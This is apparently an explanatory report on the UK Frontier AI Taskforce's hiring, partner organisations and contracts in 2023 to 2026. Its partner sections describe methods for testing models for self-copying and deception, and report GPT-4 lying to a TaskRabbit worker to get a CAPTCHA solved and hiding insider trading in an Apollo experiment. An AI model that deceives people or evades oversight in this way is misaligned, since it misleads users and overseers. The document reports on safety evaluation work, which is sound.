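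Clifford later had a clearer conflict. When he joined Anthropic in 2026, he planned to remain chair of ARIA, which pays for AI research with public money. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the government that this "creates a clear conflict of interest" (House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Clifford then decided to step down but stay for six months as interim chair, according to openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, a critical opinion piece.

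### What the AI researchers did next

Bengio went on to chair the international scientific report that Britain commissioned at the summit.

In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Christiano head of AI safety at the new US AI Safety Institute, housed at NIST, the federal standards agency (NIST, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, especially for abilities that could threaten national security, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)*. The British Taskforce had set out to do almost the same thing a year earlier.

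Some people objected to him there too. In March 2024 The Daily Beast repeated a report of a staff revolt at NIST over his expected appointment, and described him as a key figure in effective altruism who gave human extinction a 50-50 chance. He still got the job. His place on the British board may have helped by showing that he could work with a government and its security officials, though his years at OpenAI and the work of ARC Evals would have made him an obvious candidate without it.

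According to his website, Christiano became technical lead of the US institute and kept that role after it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By 2026 he was an adviser there and was running ARC again. That September he joined the board and the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. He wrote that he did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level, and that he hoped to help from inside. He kept his government post, and the foundation announced that in that role he would stay out of all matters concerning OpenAI and all model evaluations.

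## Hiring researchers into the civil service

The advisory board could tell Hogarth what to test for, but he also needed researchers to run the tests. Most of those he wanted worked at AI companies, universities or small non-profits. The civil service could only offer them lower pay, and the law normally required it to fill its jobs by open competition. Hogarth wrote in his October 2023 report that persuading leading researchers to join the government had been the Taskforce's hardest challenge.

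### From an online form to a contract

When the government announced his appointment in June 2023, Hogarth posted a call on Twitter for any "AI specialist or safety researcher" who wanted to help, and linked to an expression-of-interest form. He wrote that he had "£100m to spend on AI safety". Someone unconnected with the Taskforce reposted the call on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, under the title *UK Foundation Model Task Force expression of interest*, and told readers that Hogarth seemed to take existential risk seriously.

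Other researchers heard about the jobs from colleagues. After a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn, Hogarth thanked AI researchers who had been "telling their network to join", as well as people who had used up goodwill with company leaders to promote the Taskforce. By the end of October, the Taskforce had also advertised two jobs on LinkedIn. According to Computer Weekly's *Frontier AI Taskforce starts recruitment drive*, one was for a senior research engineer with "excellent knowledge" of training, adapting or evaluating the latest models, and the other was for a senior software engineer to build tools for the team.

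Hogarth did not describe how the Taskforce chose among the people who replied. The AI Security Institute's current process, described on its *Careers* page, may be a rough guide. Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, such as a take-home coding exercise, and then have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leaders.

Researchers who passed the hiring process could become full-time civil servants or join under other arrangements. Yarin Gal, the research director, kept his post at Oxford, and the two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project came on secondment, a temporary loan from their employer. The institute also uses consulting contracts.

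Pay was a problem for anyone coming from industry. The institute now adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of its technical staff, but Hogarth did not mention one in 2023. Jade Leung took a "big pay cut" when she left OpenAI that October (Perrigo, *Jade Leung*, 2024).

Some jobs also require security vetting. The institute tells applicants that the two lower levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain and the highest usually requires ten. It hires almost all nationalities for technical jobs and sponsors their visas, so someone who has just moved from California can join but may not qualify for a job that needs clearance. If similar limits applied in 2023, some of the people who best understood the models could not have seen the secret material known to the security officials on Hogarth's board.

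### The rules that applied in 2023

The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to select civil servants "on merit on the basis of fair and open competition". The Civil Service Commission, an independent regulator, interprets this requirement and decides when departments may make exceptions. In 2023, the Commission's *Recruitment Principles 2018* applied.

For an ordinary job, a department had to advertise publicly and let anyone apply. A panel of at least two people then judged the candidates against the published criteria and ranked the suitable ones. The department had to offer the job to the person at the top. If it wanted to pay more than 20% above the advertised salary, it needed the Commission's approval first. These rules protect against favouritism, but they make it hard to pursue a particular researcher or to respond when an AI company makes a better offer.

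The Commission allowed ten exceptions. One was for temporary jobs too urgent or too short to justify a full competition, and another was for secondments from outside the civil service. A third, which fitted Hogarth's problem almost exactly, was for "highly specialist skills" the civil service lacked, where an open competition was unlikely to find anyone suitable in time. The Commission had added this one in April 2018, when departments were recruiting for Brexit, according to Civil Service World's *Departments have the recruitment freedoms they need for Brexit*.

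Each of these three exceptions lasted for up to two years, and departments could normally apply them without asking the Commission. They needed its approval for jobs at about director level and above, and for anyone paid at least the minimum salary for that level, which was £88,000 in March 2018. DSIT could therefore hire a junior researcher quickly on its own authority, but had to make a case to the Commission for a senior or highly paid one. It also needed approval to keep anyone hired by exception for more than two years.

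A secondment could partly solve the pay problem, because the researcher's permanent employer could keep paying some or all of the salary. But the researcher would still depend on an outside organisation, possibly a company whose models the Taskforce was going to test.

Exceptions were fairly common. The Civil Service Commission's *Review into appointments by exception delegated to departments* (2024) counted 6,977 in the year to March 2024, about 7% of all appointments to the civil service. In one of its examples, an unnamed department that could not match industry salaries appointed a systems engineer who specialised in running untrusted software in a sealed-off environment.

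Hogarth did not explain in either of his progress reports which exceptions DSIT used, or how many of his researchers won an open competition. An online form that anyone can fill in is more open than a private phone call, but it is not a competition by the Commission's definition, which requires a published job description and a panel to rank everyone who replies. In its 2024 review, the Commission advised departments to record how they found each person they hired by exception, and to keep the search as open and fair as possible. DSIT may have kept such records in 2023, but it does not seem to have published them.

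The exceptions were open to any department, so DSIT's officials could have used them to hire AI researchers before Hogarth arrived. By June 2023 they had one, Rajkumar. They probably lacked someone researchers would listen to and a job that seemed worth a pay cut. Hogarth could offer both, although the job was attractive partly because Sunak had already announced a summit and got the companies to promise access to their models.

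### The Commission's arrangement with the institute

The institute's special arrangement with the Civil Service Commission came later. According to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), the institute approached the Commission in 2024. The people the institute wanted to hire were used to starting work about a week after applying. DSIT argued that the team had to be set up quickly and that its jobs needed skills that could not be found elsewhere in government.

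The Commission responded by piloting "Class Approvals". It agrees in advance to a type of job and a way of choosing people for it, and the institute can then recruit a small number of people within those limits. Candidates must still pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitors the hires closely, and after regular reports from the institute it expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since offered the same approach to other organisations.

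Leung, by then the institute's chief technology officer, said the process "enabled us to compete successfully" for people in demand around the world. Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, said it had not lowered its standards. Both had helped to make the arrangement, so they had reason to praise it. The Commission did not publish how many people were hired through it or how long each hire took.

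The 2018 rules already let the Commission exempt whole classes of appointment in exceptional circumstances, so Hogarth could have asked for a similar exemption in the summer of 2023, when he had less time than the institute did a year later. There is no sign that he did. The Taskforce probably managed with the ordinary exceptions because it was hiring a few dozen people at most, and the two-year limit would not matter until 2025.

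### Who came, and for what

Gal was the most senior scientist among the recruits Hogarth announced in September. He ran a machine learning group at Oxford and became the Taskforce's research director. By May 2024 he shared the post with Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor. An academic of Gal's standing could assure other researchers that they would be doing serious science. He also kept his university job, so he took less of a risk than someone who had to resign.

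David Krueger, an assistant professor at Cambridge, led a research group on deep learning and alignment. His job was to help the Taskforce decide what to study in the weeks before the summit. This gave him early influence over which risks the team worked on, although the team had already chosen cyber and biological threats by the time Hogarth announced his role. The Taskforce described Krueger as "working with" it, not joining it, so he may never have been a civil servant.

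Jade Leung wrote her doctorate at Oxford on how to govern AI. At OpenAI she led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most things people can), including regulation, international agreements and safety procedures for the company's next models. She therefore knew how a leading company planned for dangerous models, which was useful to a government that wanted to test them. Hogarth announced her as an expert in governance, but much of her work at the institute was technical. Perrigo writes that, besides recruiting, she mainly designed and oversaw tests of whether models could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. He also writes that she left OpenAI to become chief technology officer, but the AI Safety Institute announced that title only in May 2024, seven months after she arrived.

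Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, had previously run Twitter's team on the ethics and accountability of its algorithms. Like Krueger, she was "working with" the Taskforce, and she was to develop its work on how AI affects society and on what Hogarth called "safety infrastructure".

Hogarth did not name most of the other researchers. In September he listed only the organisations where they had gained their experience. Two were large companies, Microsoft and DeepMind, and three specialised in AI safety: Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. The researchers' job was to evaluate and red-team models and to build the tools for both. Redwood and the Center for AI Safety were also among the Taskforce's partners, so the Taskforce was drawing staff and outside help from both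 organisations.

### Counting years of experience

Hogarth measured his progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience in frontier AI. He started in June with three years, all of them Rajkumar's. After 11 weeks he reported more than 50 years, and after 18 weeks, 150. The Frontier AI Taskforce said the last increase had "tripled the capacity of our research team".

| Date | Years of experience | Technical researchers |
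|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 3 | 1 |
| September 2023 | more than 50 | about 10 |
| October 2023 | 150 | not given |
| May 2024 | not given | more than 30 |
| June 2026 | not given | more than 100 |

The figure for September comes from Hogarth's evidence to the House of Lords, where he said he had found ten researchers. They would have had about five years' experience each. If the people who joined over the next seven weeks were equally experienced on average, the Taskforce had about 30 researchers by the end of October. But the institute gave almost the same figure the following May, which would mean it had hardly grown in nearly seven months. The October recruits may have been more experienced than the earlier ones, or Hogarth may have counted part-timers and secondees whom the institute later left out.

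The total also depends on what counts as frontier experience, which Hogarth did not define. OpenAI released GPT-3, an early large language model, in 2020, so few people in 2023 had worked with models of that kind for much longer than Rajkumar had. Reaching 150 years would take 50 people with three years each. Hogarth probably included earlier machine learning research, some of it on quite different systems. That work is useful preparation, but people who have done it do not necessarily know how to find out what GPT-4 can do.

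A total of 50 years could also mean ten people with five years each or two professors with 25 each. The professors might choose better questions, but the ten would get many more tests done. The measure also has no obvious way to count a biologist's knowledge of which steps in growing a pathogen are difficult, or Leung's years of research on governance, even though the Taskforce needed both.

The number of staff is a better measure, though it too leaves out seniority. In September 2023 Hogarth said he planned to make the team ten times bigger. The AI Security Institute's *About* put its technical staff at more than 100 in June 2026, about half of its total staff, so the team had by then grown roughly as much as he planned. The increase from one researcher to about ten in the first 11 weeks added fewer people but probably mattered more, because without it the government would have had almost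 nobody to judge the quality of its outside partners' tests.

### Did the Taskforce hire from a single network?

The Citizens (2023), concerned mainly about funding, asked why the Taskforce had not chosen researchers with "a different outlook towards Artificial Intelligence". Two Open Philanthropy awards worth $1.25 million made up more than half of Krueger's grants on its list, and another $880,000 came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. He had also been a freelance mentor for 80,000 Hours, a careers service with links to effective altruism.

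Hiring through a network could narrow the Taskforce's views even if nobody in the network had received a grant. People who recruit their friends tend to get colleagues who have read the same papers and worry about the same things. Such a team might carefully test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but never think to ask whether a benefits office will use it to turn people away unfairly. Colleagues who shared the team's assumptions probably wouldn't notice the omission, though an outsider might.

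Some evidence supports this. Rajkumar and Krueger had both been at Bengio's institute, Mila, where Krueger studied under him. Three of the five former employers that Hogarth listed specialised in AI safety. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had seen the first call for recruits along with a recommendation of its author.

The usual reply, as with the advisory board, is that hardly anyone else could do the work. This is convincing for the people who designed tests for dangerous abilities, but less so for the engineers. Many people outside AI safety had trained or adapted a language model, and the software engineer's advert asked mostly for experience of building reliable systems. DSIT could have found engineers through an ordinary competition, though perhaps not before November.

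An open competition might not have produced a much wider range of views, however, because low pay would still have selected for people worried about AI. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce could "compete on mission" instead of pay. Researchers who think that AI could soon cause a catastrophe have a much stronger reason to give up a large salary to help prevent one than researchers who think such fears are exaggerated. The advert for a research engineer also said that the team wanted people who "care deeply about the societal impacts and long-term implications of their work". To recruit more sceptics, DSIT would probably have had to pay more or offer them work they thought was important.

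The Taskforce did offer such work to Chowdhury, who had made her career studying the kind of harm that The Citizens accused the summit of ignoring. Hogarth gave her a part in deciding how the Taskforce would study it. The founders of the Collective Intelligence Project were also there to develop tests of social effects. The Taskforce was therefore less uniform than its critics suggested. But Hogarth announced Chowdhury's role only two days before the summit, whereas he had brought in Krueger early enough to help plan the research. People who work on present harms also don't necessarily oppose research on extreme risks, so her appointment is only weak evidence that the team argued about its priorities.

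Nobody outside government can tell how narrow the team was, because Hogarth named so few of its members. Those he did name specialised in a fair range of subjects, including machine learning, alignment, governance and algorithmic ethics, but most of the senior research jobs went to people who already thought that the most advanced models could be very dangerous. The network probably helped Hogarth recruit quickly, and probably made the team less likely to question the decision to concentrate on those models. Ministers had already made that decision, so a more varied team would have been more likely to change how the Taskforce divided its time than to change its purpose.

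### The recruits by 2026

Leung went further in government than any of the others. In August 2025 Keir Starmer, the Labour Prime Minister, made her his adviser on AI. She remained the institute's chief technology officer, though Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* noted that the institute was no longer her sole focus. Her new job covered public services and economic growth as well as national security. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later credited her with securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain.

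Leung gave up both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She is now the institute's vice-chair, security adviser to the new AI Taskforce that ministers announced in July 2026, and a part-time fellow at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that Ollie Ilott, the official who directed the 2023 Taskforce, leads the new one.

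Her career is the best evidence that Hogarth's hiring had a lasting effect on government. She joined a temporary unit under a Conservative prime minister, and two Labour prime ministers then kept her on as an adviser. She might have reached Downing Street another way, but a British prime minister would have been unlikely to choose a governance specialist at OpenAI without having seen her work. She could also have left government after the 2024 election if she had joined as a political appointee rather than a technical expert.

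The institute kept recruiting after 2023, and by January 2025 it had "poached big-name researchers" from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to TIME. One was Irving, who became its chief scientist. In *Why I joined AISI*, he wrote that it was his first government job after ten years in the field, and that people often asked him about it because they were thinking of doing something similar. By November 2026 the institute listed both him and Gal as former leaders. Some turnover is to be expected when people take a pay cut for a job they may not mean to keep.

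Henry de Zoete was already on the board of the Cabinet Office when the Taskforce began recruiting researchers, so he did not enter government through that recruitment. He had been a special adviser, a minister's political appointee, to Michael Gove at the Department for Education from 2010 to 2013, and then digital director of Vote Leave, the official campaign for Brexit. He later ran Look After My Bills, a company that helped people save money on household bills. He was Sunak's AI adviser from 2023 until July 2024, and joint lead negotiator for the Seoul summit that followed Bletchley.

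He returned in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment in DSIT. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, asked whether the department had advertised the job or considered anyone else. DSIT answered neither question but said it had followed the recruitment rules. Because of the exceptions, a department can follow those rules without advertising a job.

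In August 2026 de Zoete became the institute's director. By 7 September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) had written to him as director, complaining that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. At the end of November he and Nate Burnikell, the Taskforce's former head of safety, signed a letter as the institute's directors to the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

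De Zoete replaced Adam Beaumont, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ who had himself replaced Ilott. The institute's top job has gone to two career officials and a former political adviser, but to none of the researchers Hogarth announced in 2023. Those researchers mainly influenced the science, and only Leung went on to a senior job advising on policy across government.

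## Partner organisations: what they were asked to do and how they were engaged

In September 2023 Hogarth had about ten researchers, and the summit was eight weeks away. That team could hardly have built tests for cyberattacks, biological threats, social harms and loss of control in time, so he also turned to outside organisations. He named six on 7 September. The government announced three more in October, and Hogarth added the last two on 30 October.

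The Frontier AI Taskforce counted all 11 organisations as partners, but its arrangements with them had little in common. DSIT paid four of them under commercial contracts worth about £1.3 million in total. The Collective Intelligence Project lent its two founders to the Taskforce. Hogarth wrote that the Taskforce would be "working closely with" ARC Evals and "engaging with" Redwood Research and RAND, an American policy research institute. Either phrase could mean a joint project or a few phone calls. He did not mention payment.

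| Partner | Field | Task | Announced in 2023 | Kind of tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC Evals (now METR) | Dangerous autonomy in AI models | Assess risks "just beyond the frontier" | 7 September | Close cooperation, payment not stated |
| Redwood Research | Alignment research | Support the work with ARC Evals | 7 September | Looser engagement, payment not stated |
| RAND | Policy and security research | Support the work with ARC Evals | 7 September | Looser engagement, payment not stated |
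| Trail of Bits | Cybersecurity | Develop tests of models' cyber abilities | 7 September | Three contracts, £658,800 |
| Collective Intelligence Project | Public involvement in governing technology | Develop tests of social effects | 7 September | Secondment of two founders |
| Center for AI Safety | AI safety research | Connect the Taskforce with other scientists | 7 September | Cooperation, payment not stated |
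| Advai | Finding weaknesses in AI systems | Explore the limits and vulnerabilities of language models | October | Contract, £122,870 |
| Gryphon Scientific | Life sciences and biodefence | Study how far language models could speed up biology | October | Contract, £52,776 |
| Faculty | Applied AI | Measure how much models help a novice do harm | October | Contract, £487,325 |
| Apollo Research | Deceptive behaviour in AI models | Study loss of control | 30 October | Cooperation, payment not stated |
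| OpenMined | Software for controlled access to data and models | Build shared infrastructure for safety research | 30 October | Cooperation, payment not stated |

There seem to be no public contract notices for ARC Evals or Apollo. DSIT could still have paid them through a grant or a contract too small to publish, or their donors may have covered the cost.

The government promised to use findings from the "new contracts" with Advai, Gryphon and Faculty in presentations and round tables at the summit, according to North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023). But the contracts with Advai and Gryphon ran until 20 November, after the summit, so any findings those two contributed were probably provisional.

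### Contracts without a competition

In 2023 British central government departments bought services under the Public Contracts Regulations 2015. They normally had to advertise contracts worth more than about £139,000, including VAT, and let any supplier bid. They had more freedom with smaller contracts.

Departments also had to publish what they bought. According to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), they list central government contracts above £12,000 on the Contracts Finder website if the procurement began before new rules arrived in February 2025. Larger contracts also go on Find a Tender. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* explains that the department first published a March 2024 red-teaming contract only on Contracts Finder because its value was below the Find a Tender threshold. When a change to the contract raised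 its value to £160,750, DSIT published a second notice on Find a Tender.

A direct award is a public contract that a department gives to a supplier without a competition. The regulations allowed this for large contracts only on certain grounds. One was extreme urgency, but a department could not use it if it had caused the urgency, and the government had chosen the date of the summit. Another was that competition was "absent for technical reasons", meaning that only one supplier could do the work. To use this ground, the department also had to be satisfied that there was no reasonable alternative and that it had not excluded other suppliers by describing the job too narrowly.

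DSIT gave technical reasons for choosing Faculty and Advai. *AI Safety Research Services*, DSIT's notice for Faculty's contract, says that only Faculty could supply the services and mentions "a unique capability" without naming it. DSIT described Advai's work in almost the same words (Contracts Finder, 2023). Each company may have had a method that nobody else could offer, but no rival could have challenged that claim without knowing what the method was.

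In October 2023 DSIT wrote that only Trail of Bits could supply an evaluation of models' cyber abilities. That claim is harder to believe because four months later, in *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work* (2024), DSIT wrote that only Pattern Labs, another American company, could supply £195,434 of work that included cyber evaluation. The jobs may have been quite different, but DSIT described them too briefly for an outsider to tell. DSIT probably skipped the competitions mainly because they would have used up most of the time before the summit.

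Rival suppliers also heard about the work late. Faculty's contract began on 5 September, and the company was halfway through the work when DSIT published the contract on 4 October (Contracts Finder, 2023).

### ARC Evals and models that copy themselves

ARC Evals worried that people might be unable to switch off a model that could copy itself to new computers and pay its own running costs. To test whether a model could do this, a researcher connects it to a program that lets it run commands on a computer and read the results. The researcher then sets it tasks it would need to manage to keep running on its own, such as renting a server, installing a language model there, earning money or tricking a person into giving away a password. The researcher watches each step and can stop anything harmful.

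The researcher also records where the model gets stuck. A model that fails at the first step is much less worrying than one that can do everything except, say, open a bank account, because a small improvement or a little human help could let the second model finish the task.

ARC's researchers had done this with GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023. They found that it could not copy itself and keep running without help. But with some help from the researchers, it got a worker on the odd-jobs website TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have poor eyesight. The researchers did not have the final version of GPT-4 and could not train it further for the tasks, so they may have underestimated its abilities.

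The Taskforce therefore got a partner that had already tried its methods on the best model of the day, which probably nobody in the British government had done. GCHQ's experts knew about self-copying computer viruses, but a virus follows its author's instructions, whereas a language model would have to work out what to do. Gal's team could have designed similar tests from what ARC Evals had published, so the partnership probably only saved them weeks, though that time mattered in the autumn.

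Hogarth said he wanted ARC Evals to look "just beyond the frontier", which suggests he was more interested in the models expected in 2024 than in GPT-4. Neither of his progress reports includes a result from this work, so it is impossible to separate ARC Evals' contribution from those of the Taskforce's own researchers, Redwood Research and RAND.

### Trail of Bits and cyberattacks

Trail of Bits, an American company that helps secure organisations hackers often target, was probably the first partner to start work. DSIT hired it for four weeks from 24 July for £164,700, according to Contracts Finder (2023). That was six weeks after Hogarth's appointment began and more than six weeks before he announced his advisory board, so he had settled on cyber threats early.

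Under two more contracts, DSIT paid £88,000 for two weeks from 4 September (Contracts Finder, 2023) and then £406,100 for the six weeks up to 30 October. The price rose from about £41,000 a week in July to £68,000 a week in the run-up to the summit, presumably because more people were working on it. In total, Trail of Bits got half of the money DSIT is known to have paid the partners in 2023.

DSIT wanted "structured foundation evaluations around cyber capabilities". In such a test, an evaluator might give a model a program with a hidden flaw and record whether it finds the flaw, writes code to exploit it and breaks into the system. The evaluator can repeat the same tasks on each new model to see how quickly the danger is growing. DSIT titled the largest contract *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), so it also seems to have wanted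 to know what would happen as these capabilities spread.

Heidy Khlaaf, who specialised in checking software whose failure could endanger people, led the work. At OpenAI, she had led the safety evaluation of Codex, a model that writes code. The Taskforce could have asked GCHQ, whose director was on its board, for people who understood hacking, but it would have been much harder to find an official who had checked the safety of such a model.

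DSIT's paperwork does not make clear how it bought this work. On Find a Tender, it reported the £406,100 contract as a direct award for technical reasons. Contracts Finder (2023) lists the same contract as a "call-off from a framework agreement". A framework is a standing deal under which a department can place repeated orders. DSIT's *Framework Award Form* combines the two descriptions as "Direct award (under framework terms)", but the framework began and ended on the same days as the job. A framework serves no obvious purpose for a single six-week job, so officials had probably just used a standard form. They also blacked out the prices as commercially sensitive, although DSIT had published the total.

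The form lists the title of the work as the deliverable and leaves the details to a separate specification. DSIT had good reason to keep some of those details private, because a thorough test of hacking skills can also teach people how to hack, and a developer that knew the questions could train its model to pass.

### Gryphon Scientific and biology

Gryphon Scientific was an American research and consulting company with expertise in public health and biodefence. It had worked with the US government and with countries in the Middle East and North Africa, according to IT Security Guru's *Frontier AI Taskforce harnesses industry leaders to research development risks* (2023). DSIT paid it £52,776 for two months' work from 21 September. The contract's only public description, on Contracts Finder (2023), is one line about the potential of language models to "drive rapid progress in the life sciences".

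A model that helps a vaccine researcher work out why a virus will not grow in the laboratory could give the same help to someone who wants to release it. Gryphon's biologists could judge whether a model's answer would save an expert time or only repeated a textbook. A computer scientist could not have judged this, however well they understood the model.

Faculty studied the other end of the skill range. IT Security Guru reported that Faculty was asked to find out how far language models could "uplift a novice bad actor's capability", and how future systems might increase the risk. Uplift is how much more someone can do with a model than without it. To measure it, a researcher can give two groups of beginners the same task, let one group use the model and the other only a search engine, and compare how far they get. Without the second group, the researcher might count information that anyone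 could have found online as uplift.

Britain has its own experts on biological weapons at Porton Down, a government defence laboratory, so the Taskforce did not depend on Gryphon for knowledge of pathogens. The contract was small enough to be a trial. DSIT was evidently satisfied, because it hired Gryphon again for January 2024. After an extension, the second contract was worth £392,487, more than seven times as much as the first (Contracts Finder, 2024). The rehiring is better evidence that the work was useful than anything either side said about it. Still, officials often return to a supplier they know, and in DSIT's *Analysis and Research to support the UK AISI’s AI Safety Programmes* (2024) they again wrote that nobody else could do the job.

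### Apollo Research and deception

Apollo Research was a few months old in the autumn of 2023. Its researchers studied how language models behave and tried to interpret their inner workings. Hogarth announced the partnership on 30 October but wrote that "we have been working with Apollo", so it had already begun.

Deception is hard to test for, because a deceptive model has a reason to behave well when it might be observed. One method is to put the model in an invented situation where it could gain by breaking a rule and seems unlikely to be caught. If it breaks the rule, the researcher asks what it did and checks whether it lies. The researcher then repeats the test, changing one detail each time, such as the amount of pressure on the model, to see what leads it to lie. Reading a model's internal workings might also show when a model states something it represents internally as false, but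 methods for doing this were at an early stage in 2023.

Apollo's work left a fuller public record than that of the other partners described here. Its researchers published a paper on the experiment behind their summit demonstration, in which GPT-4 played a stock trader and hid its use of inside information. Such an experiment can show that a model can deceive its user without being told to, but it gives little idea of how often that would happen in ordinary use.

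Before the Taskforce began recruiting, the government had plenty of people who understood hacking and some who understood pathogens, but probably nobody who had tested a model for self-copying or deception. The known contracts cover cyberattacks, biology, novice attackers and weaknesses in language models. The terms for ARC Evals and Apollo, which had that expertise, are unknown. If donors paid for the two organisations to take part, they were subsidising the expertise the government would have found hardest to replace.

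OpenMined, which Hogarth announced on the same day as Apollo, was to help build systems that would let governments and AI research organisations do safety research even when they were reluctant to share what it required. For example, a company may not want to hand its model to a government, or the government may not want to show the company its secret test questions.

### Could the evaluators be neutral?

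In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce argued that "a neutral third party" had to develop evaluations, because otherwise AI companies would be "marking their own homework". Hogarth may have meant the government itself, but his partners were going to develop many of the tests, and several of those partners had ties to the companies.

Several of the partners had ties to AI developers. ARC Evals would need the cooperation of OpenAI and Anthropic to test their next models. Khlaaf had worked at OpenAI. The Collective Intelligence Project had researched publicly sourced constitutions with Anthropic and published the results that October. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, was advising Elon Musk's new AI company, xAI, though he took a salary of one dollar and no shares. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety, had also funded OpenAI.

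These ties could have biased the evaluators in opposite directions. People who hope to test a company's next model have a reason not to embarrass it, while those whose donors fear a catastrophe have a reason to find danger, because they might lose their grants if models turned out to be harmless. The two pressures would not necessarily cancel out, and someone who saw only the final result could not tell which had been stronger.

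However, the evaluators' experience came largely from these ties. ARC Evals knew where GPT-4 got stuck because OpenAI had given it access to the model. DSIT was paying Trail of Bits, Faculty, Gryphon and Advai, so a developer could not end the work under those contracts if it disliked the findings. By October the Taskforce also had enough researchers of its own to check what a partner told it. People who used to work in an industry often audit its companies' accounts, which is acceptable as long as somebody else can check the figures.

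It would therefore have been fair to call the paid partners independent of the developers for this work, but "neutral" was too strong. DSIT could have made the claim more convincing by publishing the tests and results so that other researchers could repeat them, but this would have been dangerous for much of the cyber and biological work. It could still have safely published a list of which partners had worked for which companies.

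Ownership of a test also matters, because an evaluator that owns one could sell it to the developer whose model it is meant to examine. Under a later order form for Faculty, published on Contracts Finder, the institute kept ownership of what the company developed. Faculty could reuse the material only if it gave notice, and the institute could refuse with reasonable justification.

Developers and evaluators still work closely together. The defence think tank RUSI has set up a Google-sponsored group to write guidance on how outside evaluators can get secure access to frontier models. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* lists members from METR, Faculty, Google and Google DeepMind. The developers need to be there because they know how to protect their models, but they also have an interest in how much access the guidance recommends.

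### Faculty's political connections

Some people had long suspected that Faculty got government work through political connections. Vote Leave, the official Brexit campaign, paid the company £114,000 during the 2016 referendum. A private company owned by Dominic Cummings, who had run Vote Leave and later became Boris Johnson's chief adviser, paid Faculty another £260,000 in 2018 and 2019. The brother of Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, worked on the Vote Leave campaign and then became a political adviser in government.

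The concern grew during the pandemic. The Department of Health gave Faculty contracts worth £400,000 without a competition, citing urgency, while Lord Agnew, a Cabinet Office minister, owned £90,000 of Faculty's shares. The National Audit Office found that Agnew and other ministers had declared their interests properly, and found no evidence that they had taken part in the procurement decisions.

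By 2023 Johnson and Cummings had left Downing Street, and Faculty said it had stopped doing political work in 2019. The one remaining connection was Henry de Zoete, Sunak's AI adviser, who had been Vote Leave's digital director. There is no sign that he was involved in hiring Faculty.

Hogarth's own shares in Faculty are a more direct concern. He had agreed to sell them, but Munby's letter of 19 October shows that DSIT was still arranging such measures six weeks after the company started work. He may still have owned the shares when DSIT signed the contract. If he was already following the ban on procurement decisions in September, officials chose Faculty without him.

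Faculty had worked with the government for nearly ten years and had helped the NHS build an early warning system for COVID-19. It had also built a tool with the Home Office to detect Islamic State propaganda. Faculty said the tool could find 94% of the material, but by 2019 no company had adopted it, even though it was free.

In March 2025 Feryal Clark, a DSIT minister, told Parliament that only officials, not ministers, had handled a later £2.3 million contract with Faculty, which began in February 2024 (Parallel Parliament, *Faculty*, 2025). She was answering a question about Labour's Technology Secretary, so her answer does not settle what happened under the Conservatives the year before.

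The Taskforce's needs can explain the 2023 contract with Faculty without political favour. It wanted people who understood language models, were used to working with officials and could start at once, and few British companies could offer all three. But DSIT held no competition and never said what Faculty's "unique capability" was, so it had little evidence to offer anyone who suspected favouritism.

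### The partners by 2026

Some of the partners got more government work, which is the easiest effect to trace. In January 2024 the new institute gave Faculty a direct award of £1,054,475 for three months, more than twice the value of its first contract. According to Contracts Finder (2024), the topics included jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safety rules) and spear-phishing (writing a fraudulent message to deceive one particular person). DSIT's *AI Safety Guardrails Evaluation* (2024) records that Trail of Bits got £255,600 to test the safeguards on AI models. These two contracts and Gryphon's second came to about £1.7 million, more than DSIT is known to have paid all the partners before the summit.

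Faculty continued to work for the institute. Its next tasks included mapping how people could attack or misuse certain companies' models, under a £298,630 contract that began in November 2024 (Contracts Finder, 2024). In January 2026 the consulting company Accenture agreed to buy Faculty for more than £740 million, and Warner was to become Accenture's chief technology officer. The Taskforce's £487,325 can have had very little to do with that price. Faculty had been in business since 2014, said in 2020 that about 80% of its work came from private companies, and raised £30 million from investors in 2021. At most, its work for the institute helped it win customers worried about AI safety.

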